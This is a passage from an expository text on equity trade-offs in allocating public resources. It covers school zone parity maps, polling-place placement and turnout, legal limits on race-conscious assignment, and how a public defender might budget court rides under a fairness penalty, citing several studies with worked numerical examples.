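Fitzpatrick and colleagues defend the mixture of hot spots with two principles from the health economist Culyer: equal needs should receive equal attention, and greater needs should receive more. Patrolling only chronic hot spots would prevent more crime but leave out many places with nearly as much need. As a rough estimate, if another 18 chronic hot spots had responded like the first 18, patrols would have prevented 38 crimes instead of 24, a price of fairness of about 1.6. The true figure is probably lower, since the next most violent squares would have had less crime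 to prevent.

The evidence for temporary hot spots is thin, because the reduction there was only five crimes. The experiment also did not measure how residents felt about the patrols, and the four arrests are little evidence of their views. Chronic and temporary hot spots received similar attention, but even with the extra patrols, the chronic ones had about 61 serious violent crimes over the year and the temporary ones about 10.

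## School zones and polling places: an equal mix at each site or an equal journey to it

Police patrols go to the places that need them, but people travel to schools and polling places, so a zone boundary affects both how far residents go and whom they meet there. A school board may want every school to serve the same mix of groups, or every group to have an equally short journey. In a segregated city, these two aims usually require different maps.

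### The same mix at every site

Ryzhov, Carlsson and Zhu (2025), in *Individual and group fairness in geographical partitioning*, study the first aim. Officials divide a region into zones, one for each site, and try to keep the average journey as short as possible. They must also meet two conditions:

- *Assignment by location alone.* Everyone who lives at the same place goes to the same site, whatever their group.
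- *Demographic parity at each site.* Every group sends the same share of its members to a given site:

Pr(site = k | group = a) = Pr(site = k | group = b), for every site k

If a school takes 20% of group a, it must also take 20% of group b, and its mix then matches the region's.

Some map always satisfies both of these conditions, although many pairs of fairness conditions exclude each other. Suppose there are two schools, and cut the region into very small squares. The mix of groups hardly changes within a square, so giving half of each square to each school sends almost the same share of every group to both. Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1951 that the match can be exact for any number of sites and groups, assuming the population is spread continuously, with no lumps such as a tower block at a single point. Their proof did not show how to find such a map, and a zone made of thousands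 of half-squares would be useless to a school board. Ryzhov and colleagues provide a method for finding the qualifying map with the shortest average journey.

Suppose a town lies along a 10 km road, with West School at km 2 and East School at km 8. It has four neighbourhoods of 100 children each, and the children belong to two groups of equal size.

| Neighbourhood | Share in group a | Nearest school | Journey | School under an equal mix | Journey |
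|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| km 1 | 80% | West | 1 km | West | 1 km |
| km 3 | 80% | West | 1 km | East | 5 km |
| km 7 | 20% | East | 1 km | West | 5 km |
| km 9 | 20% | East | 1 km | East | 1 km |

If children attend the nearest school, 80% of West's pupils and 20% of East's belong to group a. Swapping the two middle neighbourhoods brings both schools to 50%, but it triples the average journey to 3 km and breaks each zone into two pieces. No map with a shorter average journey achieves exact parity. Closing one school would also give every child the same mix of classmates, but the average journey would be 3.5 km.

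The average journey is the same for both groups before and after the swap, so both maps give the two groups equal access by distance. Within each group, however, some children now travel 1 km and others 5 km.

### How the weights work

Assigning everyone to the nearest site produces a Voronoi diagram. In a weighted Voronoi diagram, each site has a weight that planners subtract from the distance, so a site with a large weight attracts people from further away. Ryzhov and colleagues prove that the best equal-mix map needs a separate weight for each group at each site. A person at a given location goes to the site with the lowest value of

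distance to the site − Σ (share of each group at that location × the site's weight for that group)

In the example, the weights add 5 km to the distance to West where group a is the majority, and 5 km to the distance to East where group b is. Children at km 1 still go to West because it is 6 km closer than East, but children at km 3 go to East because West is only 4 km closer. To add 5 km, the weights for each group must differ between the schools by about 8.3 km, because the effects of the two groups partly cancel out: 0.8 × 8.3 − 0.2 × 8.3 ≈ 5.

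To find the weights for a real region, a computer repeatedly draws a resident at random, assigns that person under the current weights, and adjusts the weights to bring each site's mix closer to the region's. The method needs only how far each simulated resident must travel to each site, so planners can use road distances instead of straight-line distances.

Zones break apart because a school surrounded by one group has to draw members of the other group from elsewhere. Ryzhov and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of drawing a fair map illustrates how segregated a region is, but this difficulty is an unreliable guide to segregation. If the neighbourhoods in the example were 51% and 49% group a instead of 80% and 20%, exact parity would still require the same swap and the same 3 km average, though it would change each school's mix by only one percentage point. A rule that tolerated a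 one-point difference would leave every child at the nearest school.

Allowing a small error also makes the computation easier. *Constant-Factor Approximations for Doubly Constrained Fair k-Center, k-Median and k-Means* (2026) requires a set mix at each site and restricts which sites planners may choose. It gives fast algorithms whose solutions are within a constant factor of the best possible, if the mix is allowed to miss its target slightly.

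### Travel costs in the San Fernando Valley

Ryzhov and colleagues applied their method to 78 school district offices in the San Fernando Valley, part of Los Angeles County, using census data on seven racial groups. They compared assignment to the nearest office with three equal-mix maps. The first minimizes average road distance, and the second average squared distance. The third also minimizes average distance, but distinguishes only Black residents, Asian residents and everyone else. Each cell below gives a group's median journey in kilometres, followed by its 90th percentile.

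| Group | Nearest office | Equal mix, seven groups | Equal mix, squared distance | Equal mix, three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.2 / 4.7 | 3.4 / 14.6 | 6.0 / 12.3 | 2.5 / 7.5 |
| Black | 2.2 / 3.7 | 3.4 / 18.4 | 6.0 / 12.5 | 3.0 / 16.6 |
| Asian | 2.2 / 4.1 | 3.6 / 14.3 | 6.1 / 12.1 | 2.9 / 14.8 |
| American Indian | 1.9 / 3.5 | 2.9 / 13.5 | 5.4 / 10.0 | 2.2 / 5.5 |
| Pacific Islander | 2.1 / 3.9 | 4.2 / 14.6 | 6.1 / 11.9 | 2.7 / 8.7 |
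| Multiracial | 2.0 / 3.7 | 3.1 / 13.5 | 5.4 / 10.7 | 2.5 / 6.9 |
| Other | 1.8 / 3.5 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 5.5 / 10.0 | 2.2 / 5.4 |

Requiring an equal mix of seven groups at each office lengthens the median journey for every group, by 55% for white residents, 60% for Black residents and 102% for Pacific Islanders, who make up only 0.11% of the population. Long journeys grow far more. The most distant tenth of Black residents live more than 3.7 km from their office without the requirement and more than 18 km with it. A policy meant to help disadvantaged groups can therefore lengthen their journeys more than those of other groups.

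Minimizing squared distance shortens the longest journeys, because a 10 km journey counts 25 times as much as a 2 km one, but the median rises to between 5.4 and 6.1 km, depending on the group. Reducing the number of groups helps more. With three groups, the median increase falls to 15% for white residents and 30% for Pacific Islanders. Black and Asian residents gain less, and their longest journeys remain long. The guarantee is also weaker under this third map, since an office could serve almost no Pacific Islanders and still meet the requirement.

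Requiring parity can also close offices. An office with no residents assigned to it meets the requirement because it receives the same share of every group, zero, and serving an isolated office can require more travel than leaving it empty. The seven-group map leaves seven offices without residents, or 12 if it minimizes squared distance. With three groups, the numbers fall to three and five.

The offices are administrative buildings that stand in for schools, so these distances are not actual distances to school. The model also does not limit how many people an office can serve, and its census categories do not separate out Hispanic residents. The figures are more useful for comparing the maps than for predicting a particular plan's effects.

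### Partial integration in 98 school districts

Moving schools partway toward an equal mix adds much less travel than equalizing them fully. *Redrawing attendance boundaries to promote racial and ethnic diversity in elementary schools* (Gillani, Beeferman and colleagues, 2023) simulated new zones for 98 US districts with more than three million elementary pupils. The algorithm minimized segregation between white and non-white pupils but could not lengthen any family's drive by more than 50%, enlarge a school by more than 15%, or detach a neighbourhood from a zone it currently adjoined.

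The study measured segregation as the white share at the average white pupil's school minus the white share at the average non-white pupil's school. Redrawing the zones would reduce this gap by 14% in the median district. About 20% of pupils would have to change schools, but their average journey would be slightly shorter, which suggests that some current zones send children past a nearer school.

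The reduction in segregation was modest largely because of the limits on the algorithm, and in these districts the requirement that zones be contiguous was a bigger obstacle than the limit on travel time. Letting travel times double, rather than rise by at most half, would raise the median reduction to nearly 20%. Allowing non-contiguous zones under the original travel limit would raise it to 35% and add only half a minute to the average trip, though nearly 45% of pupils would have to change schools. If zones could be non-contiguous and travel times could triple, segregation would fall by more than half, but over 70% of pupils would change schools.

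These are predictions about maps, and families can respond to a map by moving house or choosing a charter school. The travel and size limits came from a survey of 250 parents, who may have overstated their willingness to accept longer journeys for diversity.

Integration is a kind of equal access here, but it may not lead to equal outcomes. Gillani and colleagues cite strong evidence that it narrows gaps in achievement, but they warn that a mixed school can still have segregated classrooms and friendships. A board could therefore meet parity at every school while the pupils it hoped to help still sit in separate classes.

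### Polling places in Florida and North Carolina

Few people care about the mix of voters at a polling place, so it is more natural to equalize the journey there. *Measuring and mitigating voting access disparities* (Abbasi, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) examines the 2020 general election in Florida and North Carolina, where the voter rolls list each person's race and address. It covers 11.8 million voters in Florida and 5.3 million in North Carolina whose homes and polling places could be located.

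They measured each voter's straight-line distance to the polling place and used the number of voters assigned to it as a proxy for waiting time. Since a mile is easier to travel for a rural driver than for a city resident on foot, they also calculated two relative distances. One divides the distance to the polling place by the distance to the nearest school or library. The other divides it by the median distance to other voters in the precinct, a measure of local density. The table gives medians for some of the groups.

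| Group | Distance (miles) | Relative to school or library | Relative to other voters | Voters at the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, white | 0.92 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 4,272 |
| Florida, Black | 0.66 | 1.24 | 1.02 | 3,604 |
| Florida, Hispanic | 0.68 | 1.26 | 1.10 | 3,824 |
| North Carolina, white | 1.27 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 3,105 |
| North Carolina, Black | 0.92 | 1.05 | 0.98 | 3,106 |
| North Carolina, Asian | 0.95 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 3,740 |
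| North Carolina, American Indian | 1.54 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 2,397 |

White voters in Florida travel the furthest to their polling places in miles, but the least relative to the distance to their nearest school or library. Black and Hispanic voters travel about a quarter further to vote than they would to reach that nearest school or library. The density measure shows no gap between Black and white voters. In North Carolina, American Indian voters travel the furthest in miles but the least relative to their neighbours' distances.

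Abbasi and colleagues prefer the school and library measure because it approximates an everyday trip. But a voter who lives 0.5 miles from a library and 0.6 miles from a polling place has a ratio of 1.2, while one who lives 2 miles from both has a ratio of 1. The first voter counts as worse off despite having a much shorter journey to the polls. The measure can also hide a disadvantage when a neighbourhood is far from schools, libraries and polling places alike, as Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge.

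The number of voters per site is a weak guide to waiting time because some sites may process voters faster than others. Abbasi and colleagues cite a study of the 2016 election in which voters in predominantly Black neighbourhoods waited 29% longer than voters in white ones. Equal numbers of voters per site would not close that gap if some sites had fewer machines or staff.

Their algorithms then choose new sites from schools, libraries and existing polling places. The main one, *fair k-median*, opens a fixed number of sites and minimizes the average distance for whichever group must travel farthest on average. To handle millions of voters, it uses a much smaller weighted sample that gives nearly the same average distances.

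Under this plan, the median voter in every racial group in both states would travel no further than the nearest school or library. In Florida, median distances would fall from 0.92 to 0.68 miles for white voters, from 0.66 to 0.48 for Black voters and from 0.68 to 0.46 for Hispanic voters. The relative gap would disappear, but distances in miles would remain unequal. The algorithm's target is in miles, and by that measure white voters are the worst-off group in Florida. The algorithm helps Black and Hispanic voters mainly because the new sites are better placed for almost everyone.

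A second version also limits the number of voters at each site and opens more sites as needed. A limit 50% above the average would add 690 sites in Florida and 432 in North Carolina, while a limit 10% above it would add 1,472 and 915. A third version minimizes the longest journey any voter faces, without regard to race, but produces longer distances overall. All three ignore existing precinct boundaries, which officials may not be free to redraw.

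### Whether shorter journeys mean more votes

For polling places, the outcome of interest is whether people vote. The effect of distance is hard to estimate because people who live near a polling place may differ from those who live further away. In *A Precinct Too Far*, Cantoni (2020) compared voters on opposite sides of precinct boundaries, who are alike except for their polling places. In nine municipalities in Massachusetts and Minnesota, an extra quarter of a mile to the polling place reduced the number of ballots by 2% to 5%. In non-presidential elections, the effect was three times larger in areas with many minority residents than in areas with few.

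*Polling Place Location and the Costs of Voting* (Bagwe, Margitic and Stashko, 2026) used a similar comparison for the 2018 elections in two much larger states. An extra mile to the polling place reduced in-person voting by an average of 3.1 percentage points in Pennsylvania and 1.5 in Georgia. Total turnout fell by 2.8 points in Pennsylvania but by only 0.2 in Georgia, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Pennsylvania required an excuse to vote by mail, but Georgia did not, and many Georgians voted by mail when their polling place was further away. The comparison covers only two states, so other differences between them may have contributed.

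Distance also matters more to some voters than to others. Among the quarter of Pennsylvania voters closest to their polling place, an extra mile reduced in-person voting by 7.7 percentage points. For the furthest quarter, Bagwe and colleagues found no clear effect. They think the likely reason is that people who live close often walk. In Pennsylvania areas where many residents walk to work, an extra mile reduced in-person voting by 4.2 points, compared with 1.9 elsewhere. If officials moved polling places half a mile further from everyone, the areas where many residents walk to work would lose about twice as many in-person votes per resident as other areas.

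The evidence on race is mixed. Bagwe and colleagues, unlike Cantoni, found no significant difference among white, Black and Hispanic voters in how distance affected total turnout in Georgia. Hispanic voters there were less likely than the others to switch to voting by mail.

Moving a polling place can reduce turnout even if the new one is no further away, because people have to find it. Los Angeles County merged precincts before California's 2003 recall election. Brady and McNulty (2011), in *Turning Out to Vote*, estimate that this reduced polling-place turnout by 3.03 percentage points, while an increase in absentee voting offset 1.18 points of that. They attribute the loss to both the travel and the effort of finding the new site. Bagwe and colleagues associate a change of polling place in Pennsylvania with a one-point fall in turnout, separate from any change in distance. A plan like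 Abbasi and colleagues' could therefore reduce turnout in its first election, even among people whose journey becomes slightly shorter.

Officials can instead choose sites to maximize turnout directly. Bagwe and colleagues estimate that using the best available public building in every Pennsylvania precinct would raise turnout by 5 percentage points, or about 442,000 votes. About 70% of precincts already use that building, so the whole gain would have to come from the other 30%. The estimate is probably too high, because the simulation multiplies each voter's change in distance by a constant effect per mile. In 0.3% of precincts, it predicts an impossible rise of more than 100 percentage points.

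### Three targets for choosing sites

Planners who care about journeys still have to decide whose journey to shorten. Suppose 900 members of group a live in a town at km 0 of a road, 100 members of group b live in a village at km 10, and the county can open only one polling place.

To minimize the average distance, the county would put the site in the town. The average would then be 1 km, but everyone in the village would travel 10 km. To minimize the average distance for the worst-off group, it would put the site at km 5. Both groups would then travel 5 km, and the county's average would be five times as high. Making the journeys equal shortens the trip by 5 km for each of the 100 villagers and lengthens it by 5 km for each of the 900 town residents.

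The third target is *a guarantee for each person relative to local density*, which Jung, Kannan and Lutz proposed in 2020. In a county with 10,000 residents and ten sites, each person should have a site within the smallest circle around them that contains 1,000 residents. The radius might be half a kilometre in a city and 12 km in farmland, so the guarantee allows long rural journeys but prevents planners from neglecting a dense neighbourhood. With the single polling place on the road, every circle contains all 1,000 residents, so placing it either in the town or at km 5 satisfies the guarantee. The guarantee doesn't compare groups, so one group can still have much longer journeys than another.

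A computer cannot always quickly find a good plan that keeps this promise exactly. In *Individually Fair Facility Location*, Dabas, Khuller and Maiti (2026) consider planners who pay to open each site and must place one within a given radius of every person. They prove that even if planners may multiply each radius by a fixed factor below three, no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee a cost within a constant factor of the best, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve (P = NP).

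The proof turns *set cover*, a well-known hard problem, into a map. The task in set cover is to find the smallest collection of sets that together contain every item on a list. Each set becomes a possible site, and each item becomes two people. A person is at distance 1 from a site if their item belongs to that set and at distance 3 if it does not, and everyone has a radius of 1. A plan that keeps every journey below 3 must therefore choose sets that cover all the items, so a plan with few sites would be a good solution to set cover.

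Dabas and colleagues give an algorithm that lets each radius stretch by a factor of exactly three, with a cost at most 1.725 times that of the best plan that respects the original radii. The algorithm groups people who share a possible site nearby and opens a site close to one representative of each group. Anyone else in the group can reach the open site by going to the shared site, then to the representative, then to the open site. Each leg is no longer than that person's own radius, so the whole trip is at most three times that radius.

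Real cases may be far easier than the worst case. In tests on distances constructed from census and bank records, the algorithm served at least 99.8% of people within their radius, and no one was farther than 1.5 times their radius. A simple greedy method served everyone within their radius, with an objective value averaging about 1.5% above a lower bound on the best possible. These data were not maps of real places, but the results suggest that a county shouldn't give up on the guarantee because of the worst case.

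To minimize the worst-off group's average journey, Abbasi and colleagues rely on an algorithm whose expected result is within a factor of four of the best possible, if any voter's home can host a polling place. But planners may not know where people live, and if they ask, this target gives people a reason to lie. Suppose the county uses residents' reported locations to put the polling place where the two groups' averages are equal. One villager who claims to live at km 20 moves it 50 metres towards the village. If all 100 villagers make the same claim, it moves to km 10, where they actually live.

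Guo and Zhou (2026), in *Minimizing Inequity in Facility Location Games*, look for rules for placing sites on a line so that nobody can gain by lying. For one site, they give each group a weight and choose the first point along the line where the largest weighted group count behind it is at least as large as the largest ahead. If each weight is one divided by the group's size, this rule puts the polling place in the town, and the worst-off group travels 10 km instead of 5. Guo and Zhou prove that the rule never does worse than twice the best result, and that no deterministic rule that is immune to lying can guarantee a better ratio.

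The guarantees become much weaker with more sites. With two sites, equal weights and 1,000 people, the best possible guarantee on the worst-off group's total distance is 999 times the optimum. With three or more sites, no deterministic rule can guarantee any fixed multiple of the optimum if it ignores people's names and leaves them nothing to gain by lying. These limits matter little for polling places if the voter rolls have reliable addresses, but they matter more for a new service whose planners can locate users only by asking them.

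### US law on assignment by race

Using group status can help an agency equalize outcomes, as the Los Angeles housing case showed, but US law restricts this. In *Parents Involved in Community Schools v. Seattle School District No. 1* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled against school assignment plans that used the race of individual pupils. According to Gillani and colleagues, the decision effectively encouraged districts to consider redrawing attendance zones instead. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions. Ryzhov and colleagues cite both cases as their reason for requiring a single map that applies to every group.

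A location-based rule doesn't use a family's race to assign a school, but the people who draw the map may still use racial data. In an equal-mix map, planners set weights based on the racial make-up of each census tract so that every school reaches a fixed racial share. An opponent could argue that planners are using the map to do what the Court would not let them do through individual assignment. Assignment by location alone is easier to defend than assignment by race, but it's still unclear whether a court would accept the purpose behind the map.

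Disparate impact is a different legal question, which arises when a policy neutral on its face has a worse effect on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. *Executive Order 14281*, a summary by the law firm Taft, gives the example of an employer that requires a high school diploma. A county that closed polling places to save money could raise the same issue if the closures mainly lengthened Black voters' journeys.

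President Trump's Executive Order 14281, of April 23, 2025, aims to eliminate liability for disparate impact as far as possible. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), it tells federal agencies to give such cases low priority and instructs the Attorney General to repeal or amend the relevant regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. *Trump’s Executive Order*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, argues that the order is based on a misunderstanding of the law and says it also pushes agencies to ask courts to lift existing consent decrees. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but it can make federal enforcement less likely when a neutral plan has unequal effects.

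These limits affect the three targets for journeys differently. Planners need only addresses to minimize average distance or to guarantee each person a site within a distance based on local density. To minimize the average distance for the worst-off group, they also need to know where each group lives and have to choose sites with those groups in mind, as they do for an equal mix. The density guarantee therefore carries less legal risk, but planners who collect no racial data cannot tell whether it leaves one group with longer journeys than another.

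## Rides to court in Santa Clara County: equal spending or the most appearances

A county can open a polling place closer to its voters, but most people facing criminal charges have to attend one main courthouse, however far away they live. If they miss a court date, the judge often issues a bench warrant. Police can then arrest them at their next encounter, and they may spend weeks or months in jail. Some public defenders, the lawyers the government provides for people who cannot afford one, therefore help clients with transport. Agencies in Hennepin County, Minnesota, set up free rides for defendants without reliable transport, according to Urban Institute's *Removing Barriers to Pretrial Appearance* (2021). The public defender's office later took over the programme, according to the Safety and Justice Challenge.

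If the budget doesn't cover everyone, the office has to choose whom to drive. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) study this choice using records from the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. The county includes San Jose and has many Vietnamese residents, who tend to live farther from the main courthouse than white residents do. The client records are real, but the ride programme is hypothetical and all the results come from simulations.

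### Why ranking by benefit per dollar favours nearby clients

An office that wants as many clients as possible in court can rank them by

benefit per dollar = (chance of attending with a ride − chance of attending without one) / cost of the ride

and work down the list until the money runs out. A client who lives twice as far away needs twice the benefit to hold the same place on the list.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues applied this ranking to 22,283 cases from 2017 to 2019. They used the 2017 and 2018 records to estimate each 2019 client's chance of attending without help, based on age, race, the seriousness of the charge, past attendance, the date of the hearing and distance from the courthouse. They assumed that rides cost $5 a mile and that everyone who gets a ride attends, so the benefit of a ride equals the client's chance of missing court without one.

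With a budget of $80,000, the ranking spends an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client, or 27% less. These averages include clients who get no ride. The published version, by Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024), uses 65,193 court dates from 2017 to 2023 and assumes a cost of $5 a mile in each direction. With $50,000 a year, the averages are $6.86 and $4.54, or 34% less for Vietnamese clients.

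Distance may explain only part of the gap. In the office's records, Vietnamese clients were somewhat more likely to attend without help than otherwise similar white clients, so a ride would raise their attendance less on average. Equal spending would remove this part of the gap too, even though that part reflects a lower need for rides.

### Equal spending, equal rides and equal attendance

Suppose one client lives 2 miles from the courthouse and another 10 miles away. At $5 a mile each way, their rides cost $20 and $100. If a ride raises each client's chance of attending by 20 percentage points, the office gains one point per dollar from the near client and a fifth of a point per dollar from the far one. Ranking clients by gain per dollar therefore puts the near client first, even though both would benefit equally.

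Now suppose the office has 100 clients like the near one, 100 like the far one, and $3,000 to spend. Without rides, 80% of the near clients and 74% of the far clients attend court.

| Goal | Rides, near and far | Spending per client | Attendance | Extra appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most appearances | 100 and 10 | $20 and $10 | 100% and 76% | 22 |
| Equal spending | 75 and 15 | $15 and $15 | 95% and 77% | 18 |
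| Equal numbers of rides | 25 and 25 | $5 and $25 | 85% and 79% | 10 |
| Equal attendance | 0 and 30 | $0 and $30 | 80% and 80% | 6 |

Equal spending and equal numbers of rides are both forms of equal access per client, but equal spending gives the near clients five times as many rides. Giving each group the same number of rides produces five extra appearances in each and leaves the original six-point attendance gap unchanged. To close that gap, the office has to spend everything on the far clients, which produces 6 extra appearances instead of the possible 22.

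With $12,000, the office could drive everyone. If every passenger attended court, as in the Santa Clara simulation, both groups would have equal numbers of rides and equal attendance, but the office would spend $20 per near client and $100 per far client. More money therefore allows both equal rides and equal outcomes, but moves the office further from equal spending. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that equal spending may not be a sensible goal if there is enough money for everyone.

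### Do rides bring people to court?

The assumption that every passenger attends is optimistic. *Can transportation subsidies reduce failures to appear in criminal court?* (Brough, Freedman and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial in Seattle. On randomly chosen days, defendants leaving jail received a public transport card, at first with $15 of credit and later with two to three months of free travel. Among those who received a card, 47% missed their first pretrial hearing, compared with 42% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

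The pandemic stopped the trial after 468 of a planned 4,000 people, so a modest benefit is still possible. At the most optimistic end of the confidence interval, the cards would have reduced missed hearings by 6 percentage points, at a cost of at least $900 per missed hearing avoided. Brough and colleagues cite an earlier study in which cheaper text message reminders reduced missed hearings by 8 points. A car to the courthouse might work better than a bus pass, but defendants with the longer pass averaged almost one trip a day over the first month and still missed their first hearing as often as the comparison group.

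If rides had a smaller effect on attendance, the spending gap in Santa Clara would not necessarily change. If they prevented only a tenth of each client's absences, every client's benefit would shrink by the same proportion. The ranking of clients would stay the same, but the programme would produce 90% fewer extra appearances. If rides made the most difference to people with long journeys, distant clients would move up the ranking and the gap would narrow. The assumption that everyone with a ride attends rules this out.

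Attendance is also just a means of keeping people out of jail. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that discouraging judges from issuing warrants for missed court dates might be a simpler and more effective way to do that.

### Putting a value on parity

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues don't recommend any one row of such a table in advance. They want the office to decide how many appearances it would give up for more equal spending, and then find the best plan for that preference. They call this approach consequentialist because it judges a plan by its results, whereas a parity rule applies whatever the results are. The office states its preference as a utility function:

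U = average value per client − Σ λ_g × |average spending on group g − average spending on all clients|

In the simplest version, the office assigns a value of 1 if a client attends court and 0 otherwise. It can also assign some value to the ride itself, or give both attendance and the ride more weight for clients who often encounter the police and are therefore more likely to go to jail on a warrant.

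The second part penalizes unequal spending. For each group, it multiplies the difference between the group's average spending and the overall average by a weight, λ. If λ is zero, only attendance matters.

In the example with 200 clients, the plan with the most appearances adds 0.11 appearances per client. Each group's spending is $5 away from the average of $15, so if both groups have the same weight, the penalty is 10λ. Equal spending adds only 0.09 appearances per client but has no penalty. It is the better plan if λ is above 0.002, which means the office would give up more than 0.4 appearances among its 200 clients to narrow the spending gap by $1. The best plan switches abruptly at that value because each dollar moved to the far clients reduces appearances by the same amount. In a real county, where distances vary within each group, intermediate weights can lead to intermediate plans.

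The penalty treats spending above the average the same as spending below it. The office in the example will never spend more on the far clients than on the near ones, however high the weight. If it wants equal numbers of rides, it has to put rides in the penalty instead of dollars or set a separate target for each group, both of which the method allows.

A computer finds the best plan by solving a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the goal and all the limits are sums of variables multiplied by constants:

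1. For each type of client and each option, such as a ride, a transit voucher or nothing, a variable gives the probability that the client receives that option. Each client's probabilities add up to 1.
2. Average spending must stay within the budget.
3. The absolute value in the penalty is not linear, so each group gets another variable, w, which must be at least as large as the group's spending gap in either direction.
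4. The computer maximises average value minus the sum of λ × w. A larger w lowers the total, so at the solution each w with a positive weight equals the gap exactly.

This takes one or two seconds with 1,000 types of client, ten groups and five options. When the only options are a ride or nothing, the best plan is to rank the clients in each group by benefit per dollar and use a separate cutoff for each group.

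When there are several options, choosing the one with the most benefit per dollar for each client can result in fewer court appearances. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give an example with a budget of $1 per client, in which a $1 option gives every client more benefit per dollar than a $10 option. If everyone gets the $1 option, 13.8% attend court, but if the office spends the whole budget on the $10 option for the tenth of clients who respond best to it, 15% do.

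### The trade-off curve

Few officials could name a value for λ, so the researchers suggest showing them a curve. For each amount the office might spend on one group, the curve shows the most extra appearances the whole budget can buy.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues plot appearances against spending on Black clients for an imaginary county with 5,000 Black and 5,000 white clients and a budget of $50,000. Every client has a 75% chance of attending without a ride, but Black clients live farther from the courthouse on average. If the office starts by spending nothing on Black clients, shifting some money to them increases appearances, because the Black clients who live nearby are cheaper to drive than the most distant white clients. Appearances peak before spending is equal, then fall as more of the money goes to long journeys. Since all clients are equally likely to need a ride, equal opportunity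 requires giving both groups the same number of rides. That means spending more on Black clients than on white ones, because their rides cost more on average.

The first shifts away from the allocation with the most appearances may reduce appearances only slightly. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar simulation, based loosely on Boston, that produces at most 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half the rides produces 710. The price of fairness, the ratio of these two totals, is only about 1.03, so an office that required equal numbers of rides would lose few appearances. In the earlier example of near and far clients, the same rule loses more than half of the extra appearances because all the far clients are expensive to drive.

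### Learning who benefits while the programme runs

A new programme has no data on how much rides help different clients. The office could run a randomised trial first, but it would spend much of its money on people who don't need a ride. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues propose an adaptive method that updates its estimates after each client, solves the linear programme again and uses the result for the next client. One version, called upper confidence bound, assumes each option is about as effective as is plausible given the data, so options with little data still get tried. Another, Thompson sampling, draws its estimates at random from the plausible range.

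They ran 2,000 simulations of these methods, each with 1,000 white and Vietnamese clients and a budget of $5 per client. Both versions came much closer than a randomised trial to the best achievable utility while the programme was running, and produced better plans for future clients from the same number of cases. The trial eventually led to a nearly ideal plan, but many clients missed out during the trial. Ending it early reduced that loss but produced worse plans.

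The penalty narrowed the spending gap without closing it. Under the upper confidence bound method, spending on Vietnamese clients was $3.36 below the $5 average with no penalty and $2.21 below it with a mild one. Under Thompson sampling, the shortfall fell from $2.19 to $1.21.

These figures come from a simulation with altered attendance rates, so they are not forecasts for Santa Clara. Attendance in the office's records is around 90%, but the researchers lowered it to about 51%, partly to match other places and partly to give rides a larger effect. They also exaggerated the difference between the groups, so that 71% of Vietnamese clients attended without help. This made the conflict between appearances and equal spending sharper than in the real data.

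### Fixed rules or a chosen weight

In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues argue that fixed parity rules can harm the people they are meant to protect. Their main example is diabetes screening, where no budget limits the number of tests. They consider a test worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1.5%, which in US survey data includes 76% of white patients and 93% of Asian patients. To screen 85% of each group, doctors would have to lower the cutoff to about 1% for white patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. Some white patients would then get tests that aren't worthwhile, and some Asian patients would miss tests they need.

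This argument is weaker for court rides, because equal spending helps one group at the expense of the other, whereas parity in screening makes members of both groups worse off. In the example with 200 clients, equal spending gives the far clients five more rides and the near clients 25 fewer. Someone who cares mainly about the far clients could reasonably accept that. The researchers agree that a person may value parity for its own sake, but they want the tradeoff acknowledged.

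One objection to their alternative is that people would still disagree about who should set the weight. The public defender, the county board that pays for the rides and the clients might all choose different weights, and the linear programme would produce a different "optimal" plan for each. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to decide whose preferences should count. NHS England has a similar problem with its adjustment for avoidable deaths, because evidence cannot settle how large the adjustment should be.

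A weight is also harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can compare average spending on two groups, but few people could tell whether λ should be 0.004 or 0.0004. The early version of *Learning to Be Fair* gives both values for the same simulation, and the published version gives 0.0006. Among 1,000 clients, a weight of 0.004 equates each dollar of a group's deviation from average spending with four missed appearances, while a weight of 0.0004 equates it with 0.4.

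But a fixed rule still implies a weight. Officials who insist on equal spending in the 200-client example act as if λ were at least 0.002. The trade-off curve is therefore useful even to an office that chooses parity. The better argument for a fixed rule is that it binds the office. Officials who can change the weight every year can adjust it until the computer produces the plan they already wanted.

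US law may limit both approaches if the groups are defined by race. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest defining them by geography or income instead. For example, an office could penalise differences in spending between neighbourhoods, which would directly address the cost of distance.

### How much efficiency the public would give up

One way to choose a weight is to ask the public. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues showed 297 Americans five points on the trade-off curve for court rides. The vast majority would give up some appearances to spend more on Black clients, and the average choice among Democrats and among Republicans was close to equal spending. In the poll for the Boston simulation, only 19% of the 144 respondents chose the plan with the most appearances.

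A larger survey concerns a real programme, GetCalFresh, which the nonprofit Code for America runs to help Californians apply for food benefits. It finds many applicants through Google advertisements. In San Diego County, about 23% of adults below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish at home, but Spanish speakers made up only about 7% of the applicants from the advertisements. Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023) found in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* that Spanish speakers cost more to reach. Spending the whole daily budget on English advertisements would bring in about 36 English speakers and 3 Spanish speakers, while spending it all on Spanish advertisements would bring in 7 English speakers and 13 Spanish speakers. Raising the Spanish-speaking share to 23% would therefore cut daily applications from 39 to about 31, a loss of 20%.

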